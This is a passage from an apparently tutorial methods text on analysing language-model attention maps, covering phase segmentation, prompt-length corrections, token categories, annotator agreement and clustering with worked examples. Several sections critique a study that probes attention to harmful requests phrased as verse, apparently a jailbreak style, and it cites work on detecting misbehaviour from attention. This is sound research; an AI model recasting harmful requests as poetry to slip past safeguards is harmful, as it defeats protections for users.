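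Chuang and colleagues' results show that the choice of boundaries can matter a lot. When transferred from questions to summaries, their classifier reached an AUC of 0.853 with spans that matched the marked passages, but only 0.661 with fixed windows of eight tokens. Some of the loss comes from windows that mix accurate and hallucinated text. The matching spans also have an unfair advantage, because drawing them requires already knowing where the hallucinations are.

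### Cuts found from the data

An algorithm can divide the response into phases by cutting it where attention changes. One simple method tries every possible cut and keeps the one that makes the values within each phase most alike, measured by the sum of their squared distances from the phase's mean. If the prompt's share of attention over six steps is 0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, a cut after the second step gives a total of 0.01, while a cut into equal halves gives 0.17.

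Bogdan and colleagues did something similar by eye. In one text, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The sentences that drew the most attention from receiver heads began new parts of the solution. The model set up a conversion to decimal in sentences 13–19 and carried it out in sentences 20–33. It then calculated an answer of 19 digits and, starting in sentence 42, pointed out that this contradicted its earlier answer of 20. The divisions make sense, but they come from the researchers' reading of a single text.

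Cuts of this kind risk circular reasoning. An algorithm that cuts where attention changes will always produce phases with different attention, even if the changes are random. A researcher can avoid this by finding the cuts in one set of responses and measuring the difference between phases in another. Using the same cuts for every response also keeps the features comparable.

### The prompt's falling share

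Attention to the prompt tends to fall during a response even if the model's preferences don't change. The reason is that each new token adds a position that can receive attention, while the prompt stays the same length. With n prompt tokens and perfectly uniform attention, the prompt's share at step t, counting from 0, is n / (n + t). For a prompt of 100 tokens, this gives:

| Step | Available positions | Prompt's share | Weight on each prompt token |
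|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 0.0100 |
| 16 | 116 | 86% | 0.0086 |
| 33 | 133 | 75% | 0.0075 |
| 49 | 149 | 67% | 0.0067 |

The share would average 93%, 80% and 71% over the three phases of the verse study. On a plot, it could easily look as if the model were gradually giving its instructions less weight. A change-detection algorithm would also find a point at which to divide the response, although nothing happens there.

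Sorokoletova and colleagues averaged weights on prompt tokens only and did not correct for this drift. Each phase has its own features, and they rescaled every feature separately, which removes the average decline from the probes' inputs. But the decline also depends on prompt length, and their verse samples were on average 3.3 times as long as their prose samples. Under uniform attention, the prompt's share would fall by 37% between the first and third phases for a 50-token prompt, but by only 16% for a 165-token prompt. The size of the decline could therefore help a probe distinguish verse from prose.

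The most direct correction is to divide the observed share by n / (n + t). Uniform attention then scores 1 at every step, and a prompt that receives 50% of the attention at step 49, where uniform attention would give it 67%, scores 0.75.

The lookback ratio also removes this drift. It compares average attention per token, so uniform attention gives 0.5 however long the response becomes. At the first step, no generated tokens exist, so their average is undefined. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on detecting misbehaviour from attention maps, sets that average to 0, which makes the ratio 1. Under uniform attention, this raises the average ratio in a first phase of 17 steps from 0.50 to 0.53, so it is better to leave the first step out.

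An attention sink distorts the ratio much more. If the first prompt token receives 0.9 of the attention and all other tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally, the ratio for a 100-token prompt is 0.93 at step 49. Leaving out the sink brings it back to 0.5, which correctly reflects the equal attention to the other tokens.

A researcher who only wants to know which parts of the prompt receive attention can divide each prompt token's weight by the prompt's total at that step, so that these weights always sum to 1. This discards the prompt's overall share of attention, which can be added to the vector as a separate feature. Both this correction and the lookback ratio should be calculated before the heads are combined, because taking the maximum across heads may mix prompt weights from one head with response weights from another.

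All these corrections treat uniform attention as neutral, but many heads attend mostly to nearby tokens. For a head that always attends to the preceding token, the prompt's share is 100% at steps 0 and 1 and zero from step 2 onwards. Dividing by the uniform share would make this fixed pattern look like a sudden change in the head's behavior. A better baseline for such a head is the prompt's average share of its attention at each step, measured on other prompts of similar length.

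Bogdan and colleagues describe both effects in their reasoning texts. A later sentence shares attention with more earlier sentences, which lowers its score, but it is also closer, on average, to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. They see no reason why the two effects should cancel out. They considered weighting the maps by position, but after exploratory checks gave no sign that position had produced their findings, they only left out the nearest sentences. They still list the effect of position as a limitation.

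## Sorting the attended tokens into categories

After combining the heads and dividing the response into phases, a researcher still has a weight for every token of the prompt. To compare prompts, the researcher sorts the tokens into categories and calculates one number for each category. The choice of categories limits the conclusions, because the comparison can only show differences in attention to things the categories distinguish.

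### Grammar, source, role and meaning

Early studies sorted attention by part of speech. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, ran 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia through GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Software tagged each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and for every head they calculated

share of a tag = attention to tokens with that tag / attention to all tokens

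with both totals taken over all the sentences. They left out the first token of each sentence, which received 57% of the attention on average. In one head in layer 9, nouns received 43% of the rest, compared with a mean of 21% over all heads. For 13 of the 16 tags, at least one head gave the tag more than twice its mean share. The comparison with other heads is important because nouns are common, and a head that ignored grammar would still give them a large share. The heads that favoured a tag also tended to sit at similar depths. The top five for determiners (words such as "the") were all in the first four layers, and the top five for proper nouns were all in the last three.

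Parts of speech are useful categories for studying how a model handles language, since software can tag them automatically and each tag means the same thing in any text. But they don't distinguish a noun in the user's question from a noun in a document the user pasted in.

Attended tokens can be sorted by source. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) divides the input into image tokens, prompt tokens and tokens the model has already generated. Software assembles the input from these parts, so the boundaries between them are known. But the sources also differ in position, which can affect how much attention they receive. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In all but the first two layers, the system prompt (general instructions placed before everything else) received 85%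 of the attention, and the average system-prompt token received 472 times as much as the average image token. The system prompt contains the first token of the text, which is usually an attention sink, so these figures are probably a poor measure of how much the model needs its instructions.

Role-based categories divide the prompt by what each part contributes to the task. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved and added constraints that its correct answer already met, such as a word count. Models then got some of these problems wrong. Across seven models on mathematics problems, attention to the constraints was higher in failed responses than in successful ones at most generation steps. Sorting tokens by part of speech could not have revealed this, because the constraints contain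 the same kinds of word as the problem.

Categories based on meaning are the hardest to assign, but they can be closest to what a researcher wants to know, such as whether the model attends to metaphors.

### The six categories of the verse study

Sorokoletova and colleagues mixed meaning with grammar. Language models acting as judges assigned three of their categories, and fixed rules assigned the other three:

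| Category | Tokens that belong to it |
|---|---|
| Figurative language | Every word of a passage that a judge considers non-literal |
| Harmful request | Every word of a passage that, according to a judge, commands harmful output |
| Technical terms | Words that a judge assigns to a particular scientific or engineering field |
| Neutral text | All text that is neither figurative nor part of the harmful request |
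| Function words | Articles, prepositions, conjunctions, pronouns and auxiliary verbs |
| Punctuation | Tokens that consist only of punctuation, or that encode a line break |

Each judge had its own instructions and quoted the passages it found word for word. Neutral text is whatever remains, so a metaphor that the figurative judge misses is usually counted as neutral.

A token can belong to several categories. In a harmful request phrased as a metaphor, the word "the" counts as figurative language, as part of the request and as a function word, and the attention it receives is included in all three averages. This avoids deciding which label matters most, but the features overlap, so higher attention to figurative language could come entirely from the function words inside the metaphors.

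The researchers included function words partly because these words had received a lot of attention in their attention maps. That is a reasonable way to choose a category, but it means that high attention to function words can't also count as a discovery. The punctuation category is a problem because it includes line breaks, which are much more common in verse, so its contents differ between the two formats.

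### From words to tokens

Annotators label words or passages, but transformers assign attention weights to tokens, which may be only parts of words. The simplest solution is to give each token the label of the word it belongs to, as Vig and Belinkov did.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, converted the attention maps from tokens to words instead. BERT is an older transformer that reads a whole text at once and doesn't generate a response, and its tokenizer split about 8% of the words in their data. They added up the weights on a split word's pieces to find the attention to that word, so a word whose three pieces have weights of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 receives 0.06. They averaged the rows of the pieces to find the attention from the word. The weights in each row still sum to 1. *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*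 (2025) uses the same rule to measure which parts of speech receive attention in translation models when a sentence contains a mistake.

The two methods give the same total for a category but different means. The word in the example has a mean of 0.02 per token and 0.06 per word. Tokenizers often split rare words, so technical terms tend to have more pieces than function words, and the choice of method affects their means more.

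If the judge returns a passage's wording instead of its position, the software has to find the passage in the prompt. If a poem repeats a line as a refrain, the software also needs a rule for whether to label one occurrence or all of them.

### Agreement between annotators

If two people label the same text and often disagree, the category is poorly defined or the task is too hard. The percentage of tokens on which they agree is misleading, because they would agree on many tokens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

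κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator had used the labels equally often but at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Suppose two annotators look for figurative language in 100 tokens. Both mark the same 15 tokens, the first marks another 5, the second marks another 10, and neither marks the remaining 70. They agree on 85 tokens, so pₒ is 0.85. The first marked 20% of the tokens and the second 25%, so by chance both would mark 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% and both would leave 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% unmarked. That makes pₑ 0.65, and κ is 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.57.

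The correction is largest for rare categories. If two annotators each mark two of 100 tokens as technical terms, with no overlap, they still agree on 96% of the tokens, but κ is −0.02.

Kappa requires a fixed list of items to label, as Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs as Span Annotators*. Annotators who mark passages freely have no such list, because they may choose different numbers of passages with different boundaries. For attention categories, a researcher can first use the marked passages to label each token, then calculate kappa for each category with every token as an item.

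Kasner and colleagues compared language models with human annotators using γ, a measure of agreement that also counts how well the marked passages line up. An earlier study had found a γ of 0.31 between human experts labelling 18 propaganda techniques in news articles. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 0.16 against the human labels. The models often found a real problem but put it in a related category. Detailed guidelines helped in a separate task, where the models marked errors in automatically written summaries. Without the guidelines, Llama 3.3's F1 score fell from 0.20 to 0.11. F1 combines the share of marked text that was marked correctly with the share of erroneous text that was marked, and has a maximum of 1. Those models are now more than a year old, but *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) still found that human annotators of translation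 errors agreed with each other significantly better than language models agreed with them.

Metaphor is difficult to define. *Metaphor identification using large language models* (Fuoli, Huang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a bereaved parent's description of being "thrown into this awful universe". One established procedure marks single words, here "thrown", "universe" and possibly another word nearby. Another treats the whole sentence as a single metaphor. The verse study's instructions are closer to the second approach because they include every word in a figurative passage. Under the first approach, the study's figurative category would contain fewer tokens and hardly any function words. Fuoli and colleagues trained models on hand-labelled film reviews and reached a median F1 of 0.79. Most of the remaining differences between the models' labels and the human ones were in areas where metaphor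 researchers also disagree.

Sorokoletova and colleagues adjusted their judges until the judges agreed fully with human annotators on a small calibration set. The instructions can therefore reproduce the human labels on those prompts, but agreement is likely to be lower on new ones. The researchers don't report agreement on token labels for the main dataset. Random mistakes would only blur the categories, but a judge might also mark more passages as figurative when a text looks like a poem. That bias would be worse, because it would make the features differ between verse and prose even if the attention were the same.

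### Coarser and finer categories

Coarse categories can hide changes that cancel out. If attention to a question rises from 0.10 to 0.20 while attention to a document falls from 0.30 to 0.20, a category that combines them stays at 0.40.

Clark and colleagues' results show that scoring each grammatical relation separately can reveal a head that an overall score would miss. For each word, they treated the word a head attended to most as that head's prediction of the grammatical partner. Over all relations, the best head was right only 34.5% of the time, not much better than always choosing the next word (26.3%). For determiners alone, another head found the noun 94.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for always choosing the word at the best fixed offset.

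Text can be divided into categories as finely as a researcher chooses. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) lists 36 standard part-of-speech tags, 12 more for punctuation and symbols, and 73 tags for meaning, which are sorted into 13 groups. With three phases and four layer groups, 48 tags would give 576 features instead of 72, and a 40-token prompt would contain less than one token per tag on average, so many categories would be empty. Splitting punctuation into commas, full stops and line breaks would also triple the number of features that describe it, giving it more influence on the distances used to cluster responses.

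An empty category has a sum of zero but no mean, because there is nothing to average. *RAVE* (2026) measures total attention to each part of the input, so it correctly reports zero for the system prompt in one model that has no default system prompt. Entering zero for a missing mean would be risky in the verse study, because if many prose prompts contain no figurative language, the zeros would identify them as prose without any information about attention. Sorokoletova and colleagues don't say how they handled empty categories, and they acknowledge not testing other levels of detail.

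### Sum and mean

Once the tokens have labels, a researcher can add up the weights in each category or average them. Take the prompt "Answer briefly. The museum opens at nine and closes at five. When does it open?" and treat each word and punctuation mark as one token, which gives 18 tokens. At the first generation step, one head might have these invented weights:

- **Instruction:** Answer 0.30, briefly 0.04
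- **Document:** The 0.01, museum 0.04, opens 0.08, at 0.03, nine 0.12, and 0.01, closes 0.03, at 0.01, five 0.03
- **Question:** When 0.08, does 0.02, it 0.02, open 0.08
- **Punctuation:** first full stop 0.03, second full stop 0.03, question mark 0.04

The categories then have the following values:

| Category | Tokens | Sum | Mean | Mean without "Answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 2 | 0.34 | 0.170 | 0.040 |
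| Document | 9 | 0.36 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Question | 4 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Punctuation | 3 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

The document receives the most attention of any category when the head's attention is summed over tokens, because it is longer. When attention is averaged per token, the document ranks third, below the question. Chen and colleagues reported both the sum and the mean, under the names "attention allocation" and "attention efficiency".

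The instruction's high values come from "Answer", which is the first token and therefore probably an attention sink. If that token is excluded, the question has the highest mean.

The four sums add up to 1 because every token has exactly one label. If function words formed a fifth category and kept their other labels, their six tokens would add another 0.10, for a total of 1.10.

### Why averaging doesn't remove prompt length

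Sorokoletova and colleagues used the mean to control for category size, because their verse prompts were on average 3.3 times as long as their prose prompts. The mean corrects for one category having more tokens than another in the same prompt, but not for the length of the prompt. If a head spreads its attention evenly, each token receives 1/40 = 0.025 in a 40-token prompt and 1/132 = 0.0076 in a 132-token prompt, which is 3.3 times as long. The mean for every category therefore falls from 0.025 to 0.0076, although the head treats both prompts in the same way.

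Prompt length also affects heads with strong preferences. Suppose a head scores one token 4 points higher than all the others, which have equal scores. The exponential of 4 is 54.6, so the preferred token's weight is 54.6 / (54.6 + 39) = 0.58 in the shorter prompt and 54.6 / (54.6 + 131) = 0.29 in the longer one. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if all scores lie between fixed limits m and M, every weight must approach zero as the number of tokens n grows. The largest possible exponential is eᴹ and the sum of n exponentials is at least n·eᵐ, so no weight can exceed eᴹ⁻ᵐ / n.

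Prompt length may therefore account for part of the difference that the verse study found between verse and prose. This is inferred from the study's figures; Sorokoletova and colleagues do not report it. They did not test how well prompt length alone distinguishes the two formats, so there is no length-only baseline for their probe's 98.5% accuracy. The probe's rescaling does not correct for length, because it applies the same scale to all prompts and the longer ones keep their lower values.

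Two other results fit this explanation. The coefficients for punctuation and function words, the two categories that mattered most to the probe, mainly pointed to prose, as they would if the shorter prompts had higher averages. Length could also explain why the verse prompts formed a compact cluster while the prose prompts spread widely. If the prose prompts had 20 to 80 tokens and the verse prompts 66 to 264, uniform attention would give prose means from 0.0125 to 0.05 and verse means from about 0.004 to 0.015. The verse range is much narrower and slightly overlaps the prose range, similar to the regions in the study's plot.

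Prompt length probably isn't the whole explanation. Attention to figurative language in layers 5 and 6 was associated with verse, whereas longer prompts would produce the opposite association. However, missing figurative language in prose could have the same effect.

### Separating length from format

Dividing by what uniform attention would give also corrects category means for the prompt's falling share of attention. Each token's uniform weight is 1 / (n + t), so this means multiplying the category mean by n + t. In the museum example, the corrected means are 3.06 for the instruction, 0.72 for the document, 0.90 for the question and 0.60 for punctuation. The divisor changes at every step, so the correction has to come before averaging over a phase.

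Qi and colleagues used a related correction. At each step, they found the smallest set of tokens that together received half of a head's attention. They then divided the constraints' share of this set by their share of the whole context. If the constraints make up 10% of the context but 25% of the set, the score is 2.5. They averaged the scores over the heads in the last four layers. The scores rose during the response, and more steeply in failed responses. Part of this rise could come from the correction, because the constraints' share of the context shrinks as the response grows. This raises the score even if their share of the set stays the same.

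Dividing by uniform attention can also overcorrect. For the head with one strongly preferred token, the ratio is 23 in the 40-token prompt and 39 in the 132-token prompt. The head has the same preference in both, but its attention now appears more focused in the longer prompt. Researchers who use this correction still need to check whether the features depend on length.

One check is to compare only prompts of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies this check to a detector of unsupported claims by dividing the generated texts into four groups by length. The detector's AUC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group, so it can't have relied on length alone. The AUC was 0.865 among the longest tenth of the texts, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 31 examples. In the verse study, few verse prompts may be as short as typical prose, so a matched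 subset would consist mainly of unusually long prose and unusually short verse.

It may be better to write longer prose prompts, as Qi and colleagues did to test whether added length explained the mistakes. They paraphrased mathematics problems to make them as long as the versions with constraints. On problems that the six models had originally solved, accuracy was 92.6% to 97.9% with the longer wording and 86.5% to 91.3% with the constraints. Qi and colleagues call the drop from longer wording negligible, but in five of the six models it was about half or more of the drop with constraints. Paraphrasing may cause mistakes for reasons other than length, but the control shows that the constraints did not cause the whole effect.

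A third check is to train a classifier on length alone. *HalluCXR* (2026) studies false statements in AI-written descriptions of chest X-rays. A classifier that used the length of the description, the model's confidence and two facts about the question had an AUC of 0.858, but length alone reached 0.843. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that response length often detects hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods. Both studies concern the length of responses, but the same test works for prompts.

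For the verse study, the test would use the same folds as the main probe, with the number of prompt tokens as its only feature. A stricter version would add the number of tokens in each category, which also captures line breaks and missing figurative language. If these counts distinguished verse from prose almost as well as the 72 attention features, the probe's accuracy would be poor evidence of a difference in attention. A difference could still exist, and comparing prompts of equal length could reveal it.

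## Choosing a distance and a clustering algorithm

A clustering algorithm groups items by the distances between them. To measure the distance between two attention profiles, researchers mostly use Euclidean distance, cosine distance, correlation distance or Jensen-Shannon divergence. Each ignores certain differences, so two profiles can be close under one measure and far apart under another. The algorithm also affects the result. For example, three common algorithms can group the numbers 1, 2, 6, 8 and 15 in three different ways.

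### What each distance ignores

Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding entries of two vectors. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it depends only on their directions. Correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is Pearson's correlation coefficient, a measure of how closely the entries of the two vectors rise and fall together. This distance ranges from 0 (r = 1) to 2 (r = −1).

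The vector (2, 4, 6) has these distances from three others:

| Other vector | How it differs | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 8, 12) | Every entry doubled | 7.48 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 7, 9) | 3 added to every entry | 5.20 | 0.01 | 0 |
| (6, 4, 2) | Order reversed | 5.66 | 0.29 | 2 |

The reversed vector is closer to the original in Euclidean distance than the doubled vector is. Cosine distance is unaffected by multiplying a vector by a positive number, and correlation distance is unaffected both by this and by adding a constant to every entry.

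Cosine and correlation distance ignore a common scaling factor, which can be useful. Under uniform attention, a longer prompt lowers the mean weight of every token category by the same factor, and Euclidean distance would separate long prompts from short ones for this reason alone. But cosine and correlation distance would also miss a real difference between a response that attends heavily to every part of its prompt and one that attends mostly to its own earlier words.

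Correlation also separates response vectors poorly when they share much of their profile. If punctuation almost always receives more attention than technical terms, for example, all the responses correlate strongly. Rescaling each feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the responses removes the shared profile. The correction for prompt length has to be made before this rescaling, because afterward a longer prompt no longer changes all entries by a common factor.

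Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions, such as the rows of weights that two heads produce for the same token:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the weights that the two heads give to token i, and mᵢ is their average. A term with a weight of zero counts as zero. Identical rows have a divergence of 0, and rows that put weight on entirely different tokens have a divergence of 1.

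This measure ignores how far apart the tokens are. If one head puts all its weight on the preceding token and another puts all its weight on the token before that, their divergence is 1, the same as if the second head put all its weight on the first word of a long text. The two rows must cover the same positions, so the measure suits comparing heads on one text but not responses to different prompts. Attention sinks also reduce the divergence, so two heads that both put 0.9 of their weight on the first token have a divergence of at most 0.1.

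In 2019, Clark and colleagues used this divergence to compare the 144 attention heads of BERT-base. For each pair of heads, they summed the divergences over all the tokens in their data. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the heads on a plane so that the distances between them matched these sums as closely as possible. They saw several clear clusters, and heads from the same layer were often close together.

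Clark and colleagues found these clusters by looking at the plot, without running a clustering algorithm. The plot uses 288 coordinates to represent 10,296 distances, so it can generally only approximate them. They suggest that heads in a layer may resemble each other because training randomly set some attention weights to zero, which could have encouraged redundancy. Separator tokens, which mark the ends of text segments, may also contribute. In layers 6 to 10, they received over half of all attention, and two heads that each put half their weight on the same separator can have a divergence of at most 0.5. Recalculating the distances without the separators would show how much of the similarity remains.

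### From correlation to Euclidean distance

Some algorithms, including Ward's method, require Euclidean distances. Researchers who start from correlations can convert them exactly, as Berthold and Höppner (2016), in *On Clustering Time Series Using Euclidean Distance and Pearson Correlation*, show. Take two profiles x and y with T entries each, and standardise each profile separately so that its entries have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The squares in each profile then add up to T, and the products xₜyₜ add up to Tr. The squared Euclidean distance is therefore

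Σₜ(xₜ − yₜ)² = Σₜxₜ² + Σₜyₜ² − 2Σₜxₜyₜ = T + T − 2Tr = 2T(1 − r)

If two attention profiles of length T are each standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, the squared Euclidean distance between them is 2T(1 − r), where r is their Pearson correlation. Dividing every standardized entry by √T removes the factor T and leaves a Euclidean distance of √(2(1 − r)). This distance is 0 for perfectly correlated profiles, about 1.41 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for perfectly negatively correlated ones. A profile with identical entries has no variance, so its correlation with other profiles is undefined.

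The square root in the distance √(2(1 − r)) matters if the software squares its input. For correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, the correct squared distances are 0.2 and 1.0, a ratio of 5. If a researcher enters 1 − r instead, the software squares 0.1 and 0.5 to get 0.01 and 0.25, a ratio of 25. The closest pair stays the same, but later merges can change. Sorokoletova and colleagues converted averaged correlations between layers into distances for Ward's method but don't state which formula they used.

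### Ward's method

Ward's method is hierarchical, meaning that it builds large clusters by merging smaller ones. It starts with every item in a cluster of its own. At each step, it calculates the cost of merging every pair of clusters and merges the cheapest pair. After n − 1 merges, all n items are in one cluster. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, give the cost of merging clusters a and b as

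cost = (nₐn_b / (nₐ + n_b)) × ‖cₐ − c_b‖²

where nₐ and n_b are the numbers of items in the clusters, and cₐ and c_b are their centres, the averages of their items. The cost is the amount by which the merge increases the within-cluster sum of squares, which is the total of the squared distances from items to the centres of their clusters.

At each step, Ward's method makes the merge that least increases the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres. With the numbers 1, 2, 6, 8 and 15, it first merges 1 and 2, which adds ½ × 1² = 0.5 to the total, then 6 and 8, which adds ½ × 2² = 2. The two pairs have centres at 1.5 and 7, so merging them adds (2 × 2 / 4) × 5.5² = 30.25. Merging 15 with the pair 6 and 8 would add 42.67, so the method merges the two pairs first. The last merge brings in 15 and adds 92.45.

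A dendrogram, or tree diagram, draws each of these merges at a height that reflects how dissimilar the two joined clusters are. Cutting the tree between the last two merges gives the clusters {1, 2, 6, 8} and {15}, and cutting it one merge lower gives {1, 2}, {6, 8} and {15}. A researcher can get any number of clusters from one calculation. But the method never undoes a merge, so an early merge can rule out a better grouping later.

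When Ward's method merges two clusters, the increase in the within-cluster sum of squares depends on their sizes as well as the distance between their centres. Merging two clusters of ten items whose centres are 2 apart increases the sum by 20. Adding a single item that is 4 from the centre of a cluster of ten increases it by only about 14.5. Ward's method therefore tends to absorb isolated items before it joins large groups, although the large groups may be closer together.

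Murtagh and Legendre warn that programs implement Ward's method differently. When they wrote, one function in the statistics language R needed squared distances, while another took unsquared distances and squared them itself. The wrong input can produce a very different tree. A study that reports only "Ward clustering" may therefore be hard to reproduce, even if the data are available.

### K-means

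K-means requires the researcher to choose the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm starts with k centres, often randomly chosen items, and assigns every item to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its items and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. K-means and Ward's method are both designed to keep the within-cluster sum of squares small, but only k-means can move an item to a different cluster after assigning it.

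The result of k-means can depend on the starting centres. With the same five numbers and starting centres of 1 and 2, k-means first puts 1 in one cluster and the other four numbers in the other. The centres move to 1 and 7.75, so 2 switches clusters. They then move to 1.5 and 9.67, and no other number switches. The final clusters are {1, 2} and {6, 8, 15}, with a sum of squares of 45.17. Starting from 8 and 15 gives {1, 2, 6, 8} and {15}, with a lower sum of 32.75. Researchers usually run k-means from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest sum.

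The standard k-means algorithm is much faster than hierarchical clustering on large datasets because it compares each item with only k centres. But it returns k clusters even if the data have none. In *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, Schubert (2022) calls this a false suggestion of success.

K-means matches correlation distance only approximately, even on standardised profiles, because the average of several standardised profiles generally has a variance below 1. Berthold and Höppner correct this by rescaling every centre after each step. To expose the problem, they designed a dataset with a noisy cluster of rising series, a cleaner cluster of falling series, and ten V-shaped series that should have been equally close to both. Ordinary k-means put nine of the ten in the noisy cluster, while the corrected version split them evenly. On 16 real datasets, the correction usually changed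 the clusters less than a new random start did, and on nine of them it changed nothing. For attention profiles, trying many starting points is probably more important than correcting the centres.

### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN finds regions where items are densely packed and can leave the remaining items out as noise. It works in five steps:

1. For each item, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, called the core distance. It is small in dense regions.
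2. For each pair of items, take the largest of three numbers: their distance and their two core distances. This pushes items in sparse regions further apart.
3. Link all the items in a tree whose total length, measured by these new distances, is as small as possible.
4. Remove the links from longest to shortest. If both resulting pieces have at least a minimum number of items, treat them as new clusters. If one is too small, treat its items as noise.
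5. Choose the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities.

With the same five numbers, a minimum cluster size of 2 and core distances based on the nearest neighbour, the links from left to right have lengths 1, 4, 2 and 7. Removing the longest link leaves 15 on its own, so it becomes noise. Removing the next longest separates {1, 2} from {6, 8}.

To measure persistence, HDBSCAN defines density as 1 divided by distance. For each cluster, it adds up the range of densities over which each item belongs to the cluster. The pair {1, 2} appears at a density of 1/4 and lasts until 1, so it scores 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The other pair lasts until 1/2 and scores 0.5. Together they score 2.0, while the undivided set scores 1.14, so HDBSCAN keeps the two pairs. The three algorithms can therefore return these results:

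| Algorithm | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Ward's method, tree cut at two clusters | {1, 2, 6, 8} and {15} |
| K-means with k = 2 and starting centres 1 and 2 | {1, 2} and {6, 8, 15} |
| HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 2 | {1, 2} and {6, 8}, with 15 as noise |

HDBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, but the minimum cluster size and the number of neighbours used to estimate density affect how many it finds. It can find elongated or irregular clusters, which k-means tends to cut into compact pieces. Density is hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions, where distances between items are often similar, so researchers commonly reduce the number of dimensions first.

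### The elbow and the silhouette

The elbow rule is a common way to choose the number of clusters for k-means. A researcher plots the within-cluster sum of squares for each k and looks for the bend in the curve, after which more clusters bring little improvement. For the five numbers, the lowest possible sums for one to four clusters are 125.2, 32.75, 2.5 and 0.5. The second cluster brings the largest drop, but the third removes most of what is left, so one reader might see the elbow at two and another at three.

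The curve also bends when there are no clusters. If points are spread evenly along a line, dividing it into k equal pieces reduces the sum of squares to 1/k² of its original value. That is 25% with two clusters, 11% with three and 6% with four, so the curve drops steeply and then flattens. Schubert shows similar curves for random data and points out that the apparent bend also depends on the scales of the two axes.

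The silhouette compares how close each item is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the item's average distance to the other members of its cluster and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 for an item well inside its cluster and negative for one that is closer to another cluster. Single-item clusters conventionally score 0. The researcher averages the scores for each k and chooses the k with the highest average.

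In the division {1, 2}, {6, 8} and {15}, the number 6 has a = 2 and b = 4.5, so its silhouette is 0.56. The average silhouette over all five numbers is 0.58. The average is 0.46 for {1, 2, 6, 8} and {15}, and 0.31 for {1, 2}, {6}, {8} and {15}, so three clusters is the best choice by this measure.

Schubert tested both approaches on artificial data with known clusters. The silhouette and all eight automatic versions of the elbow rule found three well-separated clusters. On a dataset with 25 clusters, some of which touched or overlapped, the elbow rules gave incorrect counts ranging from 3 to 38. The silhouette gave 21 because it left touching clusters joined. The variance ratio criterion, which compares the variance between clusters with the variance within them, found all 25.

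The silhouette score requires at least two clusters, so it can't show that data have no groups. Using it to choose the number of clusters gave four for evenly spread data and three for data from a single bell-shaped distribution. A researcher who clusters attention data should therefore run the same procedure on artificial data without groups, and report the silhouette score as well as the number of clusters.

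### How many kinds of head

Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, clustered the 384 heads of BERT-large using features they designed. They ran 1,000 samples from a question-answering dataset through the model and averaged each head's attention over them. This gave each head 21 features: its attention to words in each of 16 distance ranges, to the attending token itself, to each of two special markers, to commas, and to full stops.

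They first used t-SNE, which draws items on a plane and tries to keep near neighbours together. The plot showed four clusters, so they ran k-means with k = 4:

| Group | Typical attention | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Spread broadly, including over distant words | 26% |
| Diagonal | Mostly to nearby words | about 26% |
| Dense and vertical | To distant words and to markers or punctuation | 34% |
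| Vertical | Mostly to markers and punctuation | 13% |

K-means with three or five clusters was also stable, but the researchers couldn't tell the resulting patterns apart. They chose four clusters partly because people could interpret them. That choice is reasonable if the aim is a useful description, but it is weak evidence that BERT has four kinds of head. The t-SNE plot adds little evidence, because t-SNE can show separate clumps even in data without clusters.

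The features also limit which heads the method can find, since they record how far a head attends but not which words it connects. A head that links "the" to its noun, often the next word, may have nearly the same features as one that always attends to the next word. Clustering can't separate them, whatever the distance or algorithm.

Guan and colleagues then disabled each group in turn. The model's accuracy on questions fell from 82.9% to 4.6% without the diagonal heads, to 73.3% without the dense and vertical heads (the largest group), and to 81.4% without the vertical heads. This suggests that the groups differ in importance as well as appearance. Because the groups also differ in size, disabling equal numbers of randomly chosen heads would have been a useful comparison.

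In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to study how two protein language models detect repeated segments. These models process sequences of amino acids instead of words. The researchers clustered only the heads that consistently mattered for the task, 149 of 1,152 in ESM-3 and 102 of 648 in ESM-C. They described each head with nine features, such as how consistently it attends to a fixed distance and how strongly it favours certain amino acids. They standardised the features and ran k-means with two to ten clusters.

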